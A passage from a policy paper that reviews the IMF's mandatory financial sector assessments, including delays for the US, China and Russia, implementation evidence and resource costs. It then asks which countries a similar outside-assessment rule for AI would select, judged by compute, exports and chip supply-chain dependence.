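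None of this looks like a refusal, since both the staff and the Board wrote as if the assessment was certain to take place. According to the IMF (2026), directors encouraged the American authorities to "take advantage of the upcoming FSAP" for a comprehensive look at financial oversight. This is mild wording for an assessment the country is required to undergo. It sounds more like the language of the voluntary program, though the directors may have been urging a wide scope, which the authorities can influence.

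As of early December 2026, the IMF does not appear to have announced dates for the missions. If the assessment starts in early 2027 and takes thirteen months, as Canada's did, the Board will see the results in 2028, eight years after the last report.

### China

China's first assessment, in 2011, was already late by G20 standards, and its second followed in 2017. The IMF published both reports. The second assessment's stress tests found the four largest banks adequately capitalized and many others vulnerable. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, publicly objected that this description did not fully reflect the results. It objected more to the presentation than to the IMF's right to test the banks. China had admitted the assessors, and it allowed the report to be published with conclusions it disliked.

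China's third assessment was scheduled for 2025. The second report came out in December 2017, so the third was probably due in 2023, making it about two years late. China kept its borders closed to most visitors until January 2023, which would have made missions very difficult in the year when the IMF should have been preparing them.

China's financial system had changed by then. The IMF described it as the second largest in the world, with five globally important banks and bank assets of more than 300 percent of GDP. Property was in a slump and local governments were deep in debt. The IMF planned to review crisis management, how the central bank supplied cash to the financial system, and the supervision of banks, insurers, securities firms and other lenders. It also planned to review the supervision of large technology companies that offer financial services, which it considered peculiar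 to China.

This outline does not mention bank stress tests, the part of the assessment that China disputed in 2017. For France, by contrast, the IMF announced tests of the seven largest banks. The omission may not mean much, because the outlines are only a few lines long, the one for India does not mention stress tests either, and every mandatory assessment has to cover near-term risks. Still, an assessment of China limited to laws and institutions would be much less informative than the one in 2017, and readers could not tell the difference from the completion date alone.

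### Russia

On February 3, 2022, the IMF named Russia among the countries it would assess that year. Staff planned to test whether the banks, most of them state-owned, had enough capital and cash, and to review supervision and crisis planning. They also planned to examine how climate policies abroad might affect Russia, which depends largely on fossil fuel exports. They listed "intensified economic sanctions" among the main risks. Russia invaded Ukraine three weeks later, and the assessment did not go ahead.

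Ordinary consultations with Russia also stopped. The Board had completed the last one in February 2021, and no IMF mission had visited the country since November 2019, according to the Kyiv Independent's *IMF reportedly postpones controversial visit to Russia* (2024).

In September 2024 the IMF tried to resume its consultations with Russia. It planned online talks followed by a visit to Moscow from October 1, and it called the consultation a "mutual obligation" of the IMF and its members, according to BNN Bloomberg's *IMF Halts Wartime Russia Review EU Nations Criticized, TASS Says* (2024). It also argued that the situation in the region had become more settled.

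Nine European countries protested in a letter reported in The Financial Express' *Nine European countries protest against IMF resuming missions to Russia*. They expected Russia to supply censored data that would make its economy look healthy, and to use the visit as propaganda. The data problem would be even more serious for a stability assessment, because a stress test is worth little if the banks' figures are false. That is a reason to distrust the results, and the IMF could have partly addressed it by publishing its doubts about the data. Publishing those doubts would not have answered the other objection, that a visit would lend the Russian government respectability.

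The IMF's management indefinitely postponed the talks with Russia on the day they were to begin. Alexei Mozhin, Russia's representative at the IMF, said he was told the reason was that the mission was technically unprepared, according to UNN's *IMF postpones planned consultations with Russia*. He added that Russia was well aware of the European objections. As of July 31, 2025, the consultation was 39 months late.

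Russia's assessment has thus been suspended. Its government was apparently ready to receive the IMF's mission in 2024, no doubt partly for the reasons the nine countries feared, but the IMF called it off. The 2010 decision obliges a listed member to make its officials available, but this has little effect if the IMF does not send assessors. The IMF also does not seem to have tried to restart the stability assessment, since the mission planned for 2024 was an ordinary consultation.

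### What the IMF's lists of late countries contain

The title of the IMF's half-yearly list mentions both late consultations and late mandatory assessments, but the list's table includes only consultations, and a single sentence covers the assessments. The IMF reported that no mandatory assessment was more than 18 months late as of May 2017. It reported the same in June 2022 and in each of the six lists below.

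| Cut-off date | Members with late consultations | Late mandatory assessments | Delay in Russia's consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 8 | 0 | not yet listed |
| June 2023 | 8 | 0 | not yet listed |
| December 2023 | 12 | 0 | over 18 months |
| June 2024 | 14 | 0 | 25 months |
| December 2024 | 14 | 0 | 32 months |
| July 2025 | 13 | 0 | 39 months |

The list with a December 2025 cut-off date came out in February 2026, and the one with a June 2026 cut-off date came out in August 2026. The IMF mentions only consultations in its summaries of both lists. That is weak evidence about assessments, because the summaries repeat each list's opening sentence, and in earlier lists the sentence about assessments came later.

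The zeros for Russia are puzzling. Its last assessment was in July 2016, and the first consultation deadline after the fifth anniversary, including the usual three months' grace, was May 3, 2022. Under the Board's rule, the assessment was due the same day, so both should have become 18 months late in November 2023. The next list included Russia's consultation but not its assessment, and the IMF reported that no member's assessment was late.

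A one-year extension for the pandemic does not resolve this, because the assessment would then have been due in May 2023 and would still have belonged on the list for December 2024.

The IMF may instead have reset the deadlines when it revised the decision in May 2021. It gives newly listed countries a full five or ten years from the date of listing. If it treated all 47 jurisdictions that way, no assessment could have been late before 2026, which would explain every zero since 2022. But the 2022 schedule included countries such as Ireland, last assessed in 2016, which suggests that staff were still counting from the previous report. Staff may also treat an assessment as on hold whenever the consultation it belongs to is on hold. The IMF has not explained which method it uses, so the zeros do not prove that everyone has kept to the schedule.

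They would prove little anyway, because the rules allow a gap of almost seven and a half years before the IMF has to name a country, and most of the large powers' gaps have been shorter.

### Telling a delay from a refusal

The IMF gives one main reason for each country's late consultation. Some of these reasons are close to a refusal by the country. In the list for June 2018, the IMF (2018) recorded "no agreement on mission dates/modalities" for Venezuela, then 151 months late, and for Eritrea, 88 months late. Iran's consultation was 61 months late in July 2025 at the "authorities' request". The IMF attributes other delays to causes such as war, a change of government or a shortage of IMF staff.

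The IMF filed Russia under "miscellaneous", its category for reasons that fit nowhere else. The obstacle in Russia's case was the hostility of other members, for which the IMF has no specific category. It used a separate category, for an unsettled political or security situation, for Syria and Sudan.

These labels are crude, but they let an outsider distinguish a government that keeps the IMF waiting from one that the IMF will not visit. Stability assessments have no comparable labels. The IMF gives reasons only for the members it names, and it named none in the lists from 2017 to July 2025 that report on assessments. If an American assessment were late, the public record would not show whether the government was quietly putting it off by never finding a convenient date or the IMF was short of specialists.

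## What compulsion changed in policy and in the use of IMF resources

Making assessments compulsory brought in a few countries that had gone many years without one, but little evidence suggests that it made governments more willing to follow the advice. Officials in jurisdictions where assessments are mandatory report carrying out slightly fewer recommendations than officials elsewhere do. The rule had a larger effect on the IMF's own work, because the 29 jurisdictions on the 2013 mandatory list came to account for about 70 percent of the program's costs.

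### Countries that might otherwise have stayed out

Most of the original 25 jurisdictions had already promised regular assessments, so their participation is weak evidence of what compulsion changed. The 18 jurisdictions added in 2021 are a better test. IMF staff found that five of them (Greece, Hungary, Portugal, Slovakia and the United Arab Emirates) had not had an assessment for more than ten years. Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were already having one about every five years, so the rule changed little for them.

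In 2026 an IMF team assessed Portugal, testing the banks' solvency and access to cash and studying the links between financial firms, according to the IMF technical note *Portugal* (2026). The news agency Lusa reported in *Portugal* (2026) that the Portuguese central bank welcomed the conclusions and said it would take the recommendations into account. Portugal had not volunteered for an assessment in the previous fifteen years, though it might have done so eventually.

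The Saudi state news agency, SPA, reported in *IMF Commends SAMA's Monetary Management and Saudi Financial Sector Resilience* that the IMF's Executive Board noted the country's progress on recommendations from 2024, including a framework for managing crises. Compulsion is unlikely to have caused this progress, since Saudi Arabia had regularly volunteered for assessments.

Countries may also accept a review more easily when others must undergo it too. American officials told the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which evaluated the program in 2019, that they doubted they would learn much about their own financial system. They still thought the assessment worthwhile, if only to ensure that other important jurisdictions were assessed too. A voluntary program cannot ensure that, and this may be the best argument for mandatory assessments in countries that think they have nothing to learn.

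### How much of the advice governments follow

The IMF's main evidence on implementation is its 2019 survey, which drew 131 responses from officials in 75 jurisdictions, including 25 of the 29 then subject to mandatory assessments. In 54 percent of responses, officials said they had mostly implemented the recommendations, in 43 percent that they had partially implemented them, and in 3 percent that they had mostly not.

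These figures probably overstate how fully the recommendations were implemented. "Partially implemented" could describe an authority that had acted on two recommendations out of ten or one that had acted on five. The respondents, mostly central banks and supervisors, were also largely assessing their own work.

IMF staff gave lower ratings, with the heads of Article IV missions judging that governments had mostly or partially implemented about three-quarters of the recommendations. Later FSAP teams provide a somewhat more independent check because they review each of the previous team's recommendations. In reports from 2010 to 2014, they found that governments had fully or partly implemented almost 80 percent, according to the IMF. Governments had fully implemented about 55 percent of the recommendations on supervision and 44 percent of those on safety nets and crisis management.

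The recommendations behind that 80 percent came from earlier assessments, nearly all of them voluntary. Governments were therefore already acting on most of the advice before any assessment was mandatory, which left limited room for compulsion to increase compliance.

Implementation of the advice seems to have increased. The share of officials who said they had mostly implemented it rose from about 30 percent in 2014 to over 50 percent in 2019. However, those figures include countries that volunteered for assessment, so something other than compulsion may explain the increase.

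Comparing listed with unlisted jurisdictions does not settle the question either, because the two available measures give opposite results. Authorities in listed jurisdictions reported slightly less implementation than those in unlisted ones, but FSAP teams that returned to countries between 2014 and 2018 found slightly more in the listed ones. Officials in the big financial centers may judge themselves more strictly, or visiting teams may judge them more generously. Listed jurisdictions are also richer on average and have more specialists to draft and enforce new rules, so even clearly higher implementation there would not show that compulsion had worked.

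The reasons for inaction differ more. Officials in listed jurisdictions most often cited technical disagreement with the advice, while those elsewhere emphasized that their assessment was too recent or that they lacked the capacity to act. Disagreement was also common before the rule. Among authorities in general, 35 percent cited it in 2009 and 46 percent in 2014. Compulsion does not resolve such disputes, because a government that thinks the IMF is wrong about its banks only has to discuss them. Since 2021, FSSAs have included a section on the authorities' views, so outsiders can at least see what is in dispute, as with Canada's objections in 2025.

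Even an accurate count of implemented recommendations would be a poor measure of influence. As the IMF points out in a background paper, a government may already have been planning the same reform. Rejected advice may also start a useful debate. In the 2019 survey, 80 percent of officials said assessments had encouraged discussion among financial authorities, and 62 percent said the same of discussion with the rest of government. Only 10 percent saw any effect on discussion with the public.

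The evaluators did find influence in individual countries. In their case study of China, they concluded that the 2011 and 2017 assessments had provided "critical input" to the authorities' decisions. But China had begun preparing for the 2011 assessment while participation was still voluntary.

### Diminishing returns in the large financial centers

Many officials in listed jurisdictions told the IMF Independent Evaluation Office that each assessment had been less useful than the one before. The first had taught them new techniques and revealed weaknesses they had not noticed. Since then they had built their own expertise, and most now ran stress tests every year, using data they could not legally share with the IMF.

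IMF staff were more positive. More than 80 percent of those surveyed thought the program added at least some value in assessing risks in listed jurisdictions. Sixty percent of respondents from the offices of Executive Directors, who represent the member countries, agreed, but fewer than half of those representing advanced economies did. Ninety percent of respondents for low-income countries said authorities learned about emerging risks from the IMF's stress tests, compared with 44 percent for emerging economies and 22 percent for advanced ones.

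Many officials in listed jurisdictions would therefore prefer the IMF to stop running its own tests of bank capital. It could instead review the methods behind the national tests and suggest other scenarios. This would save work, but the IMF relied on tests by the central bank and lenders in Ireland in 2006, with bad results. A separate test does not entirely remove the problem because, as the IMF admits, its teams cannot normally check the accuracy of the data or the quality of the underlying loans.

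The Board made assessments compulsory mainly for the sake of other countries, so the officials' complaints are not decisive either. Even if the Swiss authorities learn nothing new from a report, it may still be useful to their neighbors. In the 2019 survey, 75 percent of authorities chose independent evaluation when asked what was useful about assessments of other jurisdictions.

By the evaluators' count, 85 percent of the reports on listed jurisdictions since 2010 were published, compared with 55 percent of those on other jurisdictions. IMF staff studied how bank shares reacted to 38 press releases, publications and similar events connected with 19 assessments between 2009 and 2013. In 21 cases, the shares moved significantly more than changes in the wider market would explain. They rose after some announcements and fell after others, so investors were apparently learning something. Yet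 private analysts told the evaluators that the reports were too infrequent and too guarded to help them much in following market risks.

### The bank failures of spring 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, a mid-sized American bank, collapsed in March 2023. Nine days later UBS agreed to buy Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two largest banks, in a rescue that the Swiss government arranged. The IMF had assessed Switzerland in 2019 and the United States in 2020, and both times criticized arrangements that later mattered in these crises.

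Silicon Valley Bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money. A 2018 law and the regulations that followed had eased the requirements on banks of its size, and it did not have to meet the standard rule on holding enough cash and easily sold assets. In its 2020 assessment, the IMF had recommended that regulators review these lighter requirements.

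They had just finished introducing it, under a law Congress passed for the purpose, and were unlikely to reverse it because visiting specialists disagreed. It is also unclear how much the stricter rule would have helped, since customers withdrew about a quarter of the bank's deposits in one day. The Federal Reserve's own review put much of the blame on its supervisors, who were slow to see how serious the bank's problems were and to make it fix them.

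Credit Suisse met its capital requirements almost to the end, but years of losses and scandals had destroyed its clients' trust. In 2019 the IMF had advised Switzerland to strengthen its financial supervisor, FINMA, and reduce FINMA's reliance on audit firms that the banks hired and paid. FINMA could not make all these changes alone, because its powers and independence depend on legislation. After Credit Suisse's rescue, FINMA publicly asked for stronger powers, including the power to fine banks.

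In both countries, the IMF had pointed to a weak part of the system without foreseeing which bank would fail or how, which is a better result than in Ireland. But assessors make dozens of suggestions, so after almost any bank failure someone could find a recommendation that looks relevant. Nobody can count the failures that earlier advice may have prevented, either.

The two cases show how little a warning can achieve when domestic politicians have chosen a different policy. Sanctions might have made the American and Swiss authorities take the advice more seriously, but they would also have put the same pressure on authorities to follow bad advice. Ireland's banks would still have failed even if the country had carried out every recommendation it received in 2006.

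### How quickly the findings fade

Even IMF staff soon stop using much of what an assessment finds. In the year of an FSSA, 90 percent of Article IV reports discuss the conclusions of its stress tests, according to the IMF. The share falls to 47 percent one year later and 15 percent after two years.

Some of this decline is sensible, because banks' balance sheets and the economy can change a great deal in a year, and national authorities may have run newer tests. Officials in many countries told the evaluators that a risk assessment can be out of date within 18 to 24 months. Preparing one takes just as long, from the first contact with the authorities to the Board discussion. If the findings stay useful for two years after the Board sees them, a country on a five-year cycle has no current risk assessment for the other three.

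The evaluators found that attention to recommendations also faded, although advice on supervision should stay relevant for longer because changes in interest rates do not fix weak supervision. In the first consultation after an assessment, staff usually asked what the government had done and listed the answers in a table. By the second year there was usually little follow-up. The tables rely on governments' own reports, so they are open to the same doubts as the survey.

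Weak links between FSAPs and Article IV consultations are probably part of the reason. Half of the Executive Directors who answered the 2019 survey thought FSAP findings were poorly integrated into the consultations. None said they were well integrated, although 64 percent of the IMF staff who lead or review consultations said they were.

A recent assessment seems to improve a country's annual Article IV report. IMF staff checked how many of these reports from 2014 to 2019 tied their advice on protecting the whole financial system to a clear account of the risks. The share was 68 percent for countries with an assessment in the previous three years and 58 percent for the others. It was 73 percent for listed jurisdictions and 56 percent for unlisted ones. This is some evidence that the list has improved surveillance, though the IMF would probably pay closer attention to the largest financial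 sectors anyway.

### The cost to countries outside the list

By December 2013, according to the IMF, most Executive Directors were worried that the focus on large financial sectors had made voluntary assessments harder to get. They wanted enough resources for countries where assessments were not mandatory, and suggested reallocating staff or increasing the budget. A few proposed that countries assess themselves, with the IMF checking the quality.

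The IMF conducted about 18 to 20 assessments a year before 2009, but only 14 or 15 a year by 2014. Most of the reduction was among low-income countries and others outside the mandatory list, and coverage fell mainly in sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East.

IMF staff were more reassuring in 2021. Of the 71 assessments completed since the 2014 review, 39 (55 percent) were voluntary. Staff also judged from the waiting time of about a year that the supply of voluntary assessments roughly matched demand.

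A majority share is compatible with a steep fall in numbers. The evaluators' figures, which are three-year averages, allow a rough comparison.

| Assessments per year | 2010 financial year | Around 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed jurisdictions | under 2 | about 5 |
| All others | about 19 | about 8 |
| Total | 21 | about 13 |

Voluntary assessments were still the majority around 2017, but there were fewer than half as many as in 2010.

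Compulsion explains only part of the fall in assessments of unlisted countries, because the staff time available to them fell much less than the number of assessments they received. The whole program used 22 staff-years in the 2010 financial year, so unlisted countries can have received no more than that. In 2017, the program used more than 55, which was unusually high. Listed jurisdictions took about two-thirds of the resources, which would have left roughly 18 staff-years for unlisted countries that year. In the average year from 2013 to 2017, unlisted countries probably received about 13.

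The largest change was in the staff time each voluntary assessment took, which rose from an average of about 1.5 staff-years in 2013 to nearly 3 in 2017, as teams covered more subjects and governments asked for more detailed grading against international standards. Assessments of the large financial centers used most of the additional resources, and the remainder covered fewer assessments than before. Without the compulsory list, the IMF could have used some of the increase to maintain the number of assessments elsewhere.

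The claim that supply matched demand is also weaker than it looks, because waiting times cover only countries that applied, and a government that expects to rank low may not apply. In the evaluators' survey, 70 percent of respondents for low-income countries wanted more frequent assessments. More than 60 percent of the Executive Directors surveyed in 2019 thought the program had too few resources to cover more countries.

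Since 2017, the IMF has offered low-income and lower-middle-income countries a partial substitute for a full FSAP assessment. On request, they can receive a Financial Sector Stability Review, a donor-funded diagnosis of weaknesses in the financial sector that leads to technical help. In 2021, 38 members had never volunteered for an FSAP review, and 26 of them qualified for this alternative. It probably suits many of them better than a full assessment, but it depends on continued donor funding.

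### The case for a more risk-based frequency

The evaluators wanted the IMF to link the frequency of assessments more closely to risk. Their findings suggest that some staff time is going where it achieves least, since officials in rich countries see diminishing returns while poorer countries want more assessments. The five jurisdictions with the most important financial systems took around 20 percent of the program's resources. Gerard Caprio, an economist who studied the program for the evaluation, also suggested that the IMF keep analyzing countries from headquarters between missions and choose a narrower set of topics for each assessment.

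If ten jurisdictions moved from a five-year to a ten-year cycle, the IMF would conduct one fewer compulsory assessment a year. Based on the average staff time in the 2021 review, that would free about four staff-years, enough for two or three voluntary assessments. But a financial sector whose collapse would hurt many other countries could then go a decade without a thorough examination, and officials who see little value in an assessment may have missed something.

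Staff presented the 2021 list of jurisdictions to be assessed every ten years as a step toward the evaluators' recommendation. But the list lengthened only Poland's interval between assessments, and staff expected the expansion of mandatory assessments to require another one and a half staff-years annually.

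## Which countries a similar rule would select in AI

A rule like the IMF's would select the United States and China on almost any measure of AI size. The rest of the list would depend heavily on the measure and the threshold. A few of those other countries matter far more than their size suggests, because they make products that no other country can yet make.

### Size

The closest counterpart to a financial sector's assets is compute, the processing capacity of the specialized chips that train and run AI systems. Analysts add up different chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

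Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). For large chip clusters in May 2025, Epoch AI put the American share at about three-quarters and China's at 15 percent. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's digest of similar data, puts the European Union's share below 5 percent and that of all remaining countries together at 5 percent.

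Two countries therefore have between 82 and 90 percent of the total, while the IMF needed 25 jurisdictions to cover almost 90 percent of the financial system. An AI list of 25 would include 23 countries averaging less than 1 percent each. Unlike in finance, shares drop sharply after the second country, so a rule based on compute alone could reasonably stop there.

Counting models gives a similar result. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom with one each. But Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, using criteria such as technical advances or frequent citation, and a model with authors in two countries can count for both. A government that wanted to stay off the list could fairly object to this discretion. Poleg weights the models by the compute used to train them,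 and on that measure the United States and China account for nearly all of the total.

Cruder measures can change a country's share. The United States has 5,427 data centers, 45 percent of the world total according to The Asset. No other country has a tenth as many, so China would have less than 5 percent. If a rule counted chips regardless of their computing power, China's share would be 18 percent instead of 10, because China relies more on weaker chips.

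A ranking by Voronoi (2025) shows how badly a measure can go wrong. It puts the United Arab Emirates second in the world, with 23 million H100-equivalents from about 188,000 chips, which would make each chip as powerful as more than 120 H100s. The American figure, 39.6 million, is more than twice the world total in the Stanford report. The most likely explanation is that the ranking includes unbuilt data centers.

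Even careful estimates are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, but the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China would easily qualify for a list even on the low figures, but errors matter more for countries near the threshold. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

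### Interconnectedness

A country's AI sector matters abroad if other countries rely on its models, chips or cloud computing. Trade figures measure part of this reliance. Allianz Trade ranks China first among exporters of AI-related goods, with 18 percent of world trade in them, followed by Taiwan with 12 percent and Hong Kong with 11. Singapore has 7 percent, South Korea 6, Malaysia 4 and Japan 3.

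This ranking presumably overstates the importance of Hong Kong and Singapore, because they are trading hubs and some of their exports just pass through. It also leaves out models and cloud services, because it is based on trade in goods. An Indonesian company's use of an American model, for example, would not be included. The IMF could draw on decades of data about cross-border loans and securities, but nothing comparable seems to exist for the use of AI.

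The IMF's current method, clique percolation, would not suit AI even with better data. It relies on groups of countries that are all linked to one another, but countries that buy AI have strong links to their suppliers and few to each other. If 40 countries depended on American AI and had no strong links among themselves, no three countries would all be linked, so a search for cliques of three would select no country, not even the United States.

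Suppose that 15 of the 40 also depend on China, and that the United States and China have a strong link. Each of the 15 forms a clique with the two suppliers. Because these cliques all share the American–Chinese link, they merge into a core of 17 countries. If export controls cut that link, all 17 drop off the list, although the 40 customers depend on their suppliers as much as before.

A simpler measure would be how much other countries would lose if one country stopped supplying them. Epoch AI has done something like this for chips, using tables of what each industry buys from others to model a disruption in Taiwan and a break in trade. It found China 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in chip supply.

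### Substitutability

IMF staff dropped substitutability as a criterion for finance, but it is easier to see in chip-making. Atradius, a trade credit insurer, says AI hardware depends particularly on Nvidia in the United States for chip design, TSMC in Taiwan for manufacturing the most advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands for the extreme ultraviolet machines used in chip-making. Stanford HAI reports that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, though its American expansion began operating in 2025. TSMC also does the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

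A rule could select countries based on their share of the supply of an essential product and how long other countries would need to replace that supply. The share is a matter of fact, but estimating the replacement time requires engineering judgment, which a government could dispute.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to chip design, and records which of 47 countries and territories take part in each. This record could help identify sole suppliers. But ranking countries by their number of positions would be misleading, because a country with nine minor positions would outrank a country with one that nobody else could fill.

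Considering substitutability also brings in a different kind of harm, the loss of supply. If Taiwan's factories stopped, other countries would lose access to new chips. By contrast, a powerful model that helped criminals attack foreign hospitals would cause harm while working as built. Being a sole supplier is a better guide to the first danger, while compute and the number of models are better guides to the second. The IMF had less need to separate the two because a failing bank both harms its creditors and stops serving its customers. Anyone drafting an AI rule would have to specify which danger it is meant to address.

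### An illustrative ranking

The ranking below is only illustrative. It averages a country's share of the 95 notable models of 2025 and its share of exports of AI-related goods. It covers the United States and the seven Asian economies among the top ten exporters. Economies without a model in Stanford HAI's country chart score zero for models. The American export share can be no higher than Hong Kong's, because Hong Kong ranked third.

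| | Share of notable models (percent) | Share of exports (percent) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52.6 | at most 11 | 26 to 32 |
| China | 31.6 | 18 | 24.8 |
| Hong Kong | 1.1 | 11 | 6.0 |
| Taiwan | 0 | 12 | 6.0 |
| South Korea | 5.3 | 6 | 5.6 |
| Singapore | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Malaysia | 0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Japan | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

The top two are unsurprising, but Taiwan, without which the world would have hardly any new AI chips, only ties with Hong Kong. Averaging hides the importance of a country that is vital in only one respect, and the IMF's 2010 index had the same problem.

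The lists below follow the IMF's later principle that a high score on one measure is enough for a country to be selected. They use the same export figures and add compute as a third measure.

| Threshold (percent of world total) | Countries that reach it on at least one measure | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | United States, China, Taiwan, Hong Kong | 4 |
| 5 | the same, plus South Korea and Singapore | 6 |
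| 1 | the same, plus Canada, France, Japan, Malaysia and the United Kingdom | at least 11 |

A test for sole suppliers would add the Netherlands to each list. The last row is a minimum because several other countries probably have 1 percent of world compute or of exports.

The list of countries that meet the lower threshold is also very sensitive to small changes in the number of models. Canada, France and the United Kingdom each qualify with one of the 95 notable models, or 1.05 percent. If developers elsewhere had released six more, all three would have fallen below 1 percent. Reaching 25 countries would probably require a threshold so low that chance differences this small would determine whether many of them qualified.

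### Hard cases

Any sensible list would include Taiwan, but the IMF's own rule could not cover it because Taiwan is not a member. Hong Kong takes part as a territory of China, but Taiwan's government would be very unlikely to accept an assessment on that basis. The database behind the World Trade Atlas records Taiwan's exports under "Other Asia, nes", a residual category. That category had the largest share of world integrated circuit exports in 2024, at 23.9 percent, so a mechanical rule using these data would list "Other Asia, nes" first instead of naming Taiwan.

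The Netherlands is a clearer test of substitutability because its case rests on the machines of one company, ASML. The country has no notable model in the Stanford chart and at most a small part of the European Union's modest share of compute. It would make sense to review export licensing and ASML's security, but a review of Dutch AI developers would have little to do with why the country was listed.

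The countries a similar rule selects could depend on whether it counts compute by location or by owner. Counting by location could put Malaysia high on the list, since it was on course to become the world's third-largest data center country by 2026, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. Counting by owner would attribute much of the world's capacity to the United States, since five American companies own 71 percent of it, by Epoch AI's estimate. Liu and Turobov find similar differences in the supply chain. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine positions, but only one activity takes place on Swiss territory. Companies with headquarters in Vietnam hold one position, while four activities take place there.

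Neither method shows who uses the machines. Epoch AI points out that most developers of the leading models do not own the chips they use, and Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI chips, noted in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that users can connect from anywhere. It can also be hard to tell who owns the machines. C4ADS (2026), an investigative group, describes a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

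Location is still the better basis for some purposes, because the host government controls permits for data centers and its police would respond to a break-in. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may take a growing interest in these data centers. Malaysia has introduced licenses for advanced American chips, according to Pacific Forum's *The Pilot*. But the host may know little about how a foreign company tests the model it runs there, so a rule aimed at dangerous models would have to select the developer's home country.

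Openly released models fit neither approach. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. The amount of compute located in China therefore understates how much Chinese AI matters abroad. Downloads would be a better measure, though one download can serve a single hobbyist or a million customers.

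Open models also weaken the case for assessing the country of origin at regular intervals. A supervisor can order a bank to reduce its foreign lending, but no government can recall a model that people abroad have already copied. Before a model is released, assessors would have to examine how its developer decides what to release.

### Importance or weak safeguards

The IMF's best reason for leaving vulnerability out of its criteria is the risk of starting a panic. That reason is weaker in AI because a report of poor safeguards would not set off anything like a bank run, though it could show smugglers and hackers which countries to target.

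A rule based only on a country's importance would miss gaps in its export controls, such as Taiwan's. In June 2026 Taiwan was considering tighter controls on sales of AI chips to China, but unauthorized exports to China were not yet a crime there, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). That gap was serious because of the importance of Taiwan's factories, and it would hardly matter in a country that makes no advanced chips.

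Countries could be selected by importance, and those with known weaknesses in their safeguards should probably be assessed first. Selecting countries by their safeguards would require somebody to judge these before the assessment, as with vulnerable banks, and governments would contest the findings. But selecting by importance might miss a small country with one dangerous model and no supervision. A low threshold for highly capable models, whatever the country's total compute, would bring in some of these countries.

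### Existing lists and how fast they date

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework already tried sorting countries by rule, placing them in tiers that governed their access to advanced chips. CSIS objected that it would hurt countries such as Malaysia, India and the United Arab Emirates, which had built their AI plans on buying more compute, and might push them toward Chinese technology. The government has since withdrawn the framework, as CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* notes. A list that only triggered a review would burden the listed countries much less, so it should meet less resistance.

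Other papers group countries for different purposes. TRENDS Group's *The Compute Hierarchy* describes three tiers of countries to show how compute creates power and dependence. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) address democracies, which they think have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. A coalition can choose its members by their politics, but a rule for assessing risk that did so would exclude China and lose the even-handedness that the IMF claims for its list.

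Any fixed list would also soon be out of date. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it would grow about 390-fold in the five years between IMF reviews. A threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents, now about 0.6 percent of the Stanford total, would shrink to less than 0.002 percent. Thresholds would therefore have to be set as shares of the world total.

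Countries' shares can also change. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) argues that military spending and the wish for technological independence may soon challenge the idea of a two-country race. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects less change at the top. It assumes that in 2031 the United States will have about 69 percent of compute, China around 15 percent, Europe 5 percent and the rest of the world 11 percent. If that is roughly right, the top two countries could stay the same for years while the lower ranks changed often. Updating the list annually would take little work compared with an assessment, provided somebody kept collecting the data. Epoch AI has already retired its database of chip clusters, which covered only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity.

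## Whether AI-leading states could be held to outside assessment

The IMF's rule is an unusual precedent because it puts the strongest countries under the closest scrutiny. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries keep nuclear material out of weapons, but under the Non-Proliferation Treaty it verifies only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons (Trager, Harack et al., *International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023).

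The case for extending the IMF's rule to AI starts from harm that crosses borders. When a large bank fails, people abroad lose money although they had no say in how its home country supervised it, so their governments have a fair claim to know whether that supervision works. The IMF met this claim with a rule that selected countries by the size and links of their financial sectors, without accusing any of wrongdoing. The United States, which had turned down every request before the 2008 crisis, let the assessors in. China allowed publication of IMF conclusions it disliked. A powerful AI model can also do cross-border damage, for instance by helping criminals break into a hospital's computers in another country. If the American and Chinese governments can open their bank supervision to outsiders, it is not obvious why they should keep their AI oversight closed.

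The IMF's record shows that great powers do not object in principle to outside assessment. But the IMF started with a treaty that already obliged its members to consult, a staff that governments recognized, written codes of good supervision and a working method for handling confidential information. Most of the governments had also promised to take part before assessments became mandatory. A body assessing AI would have to find or build each of these.

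### Proposals that come close

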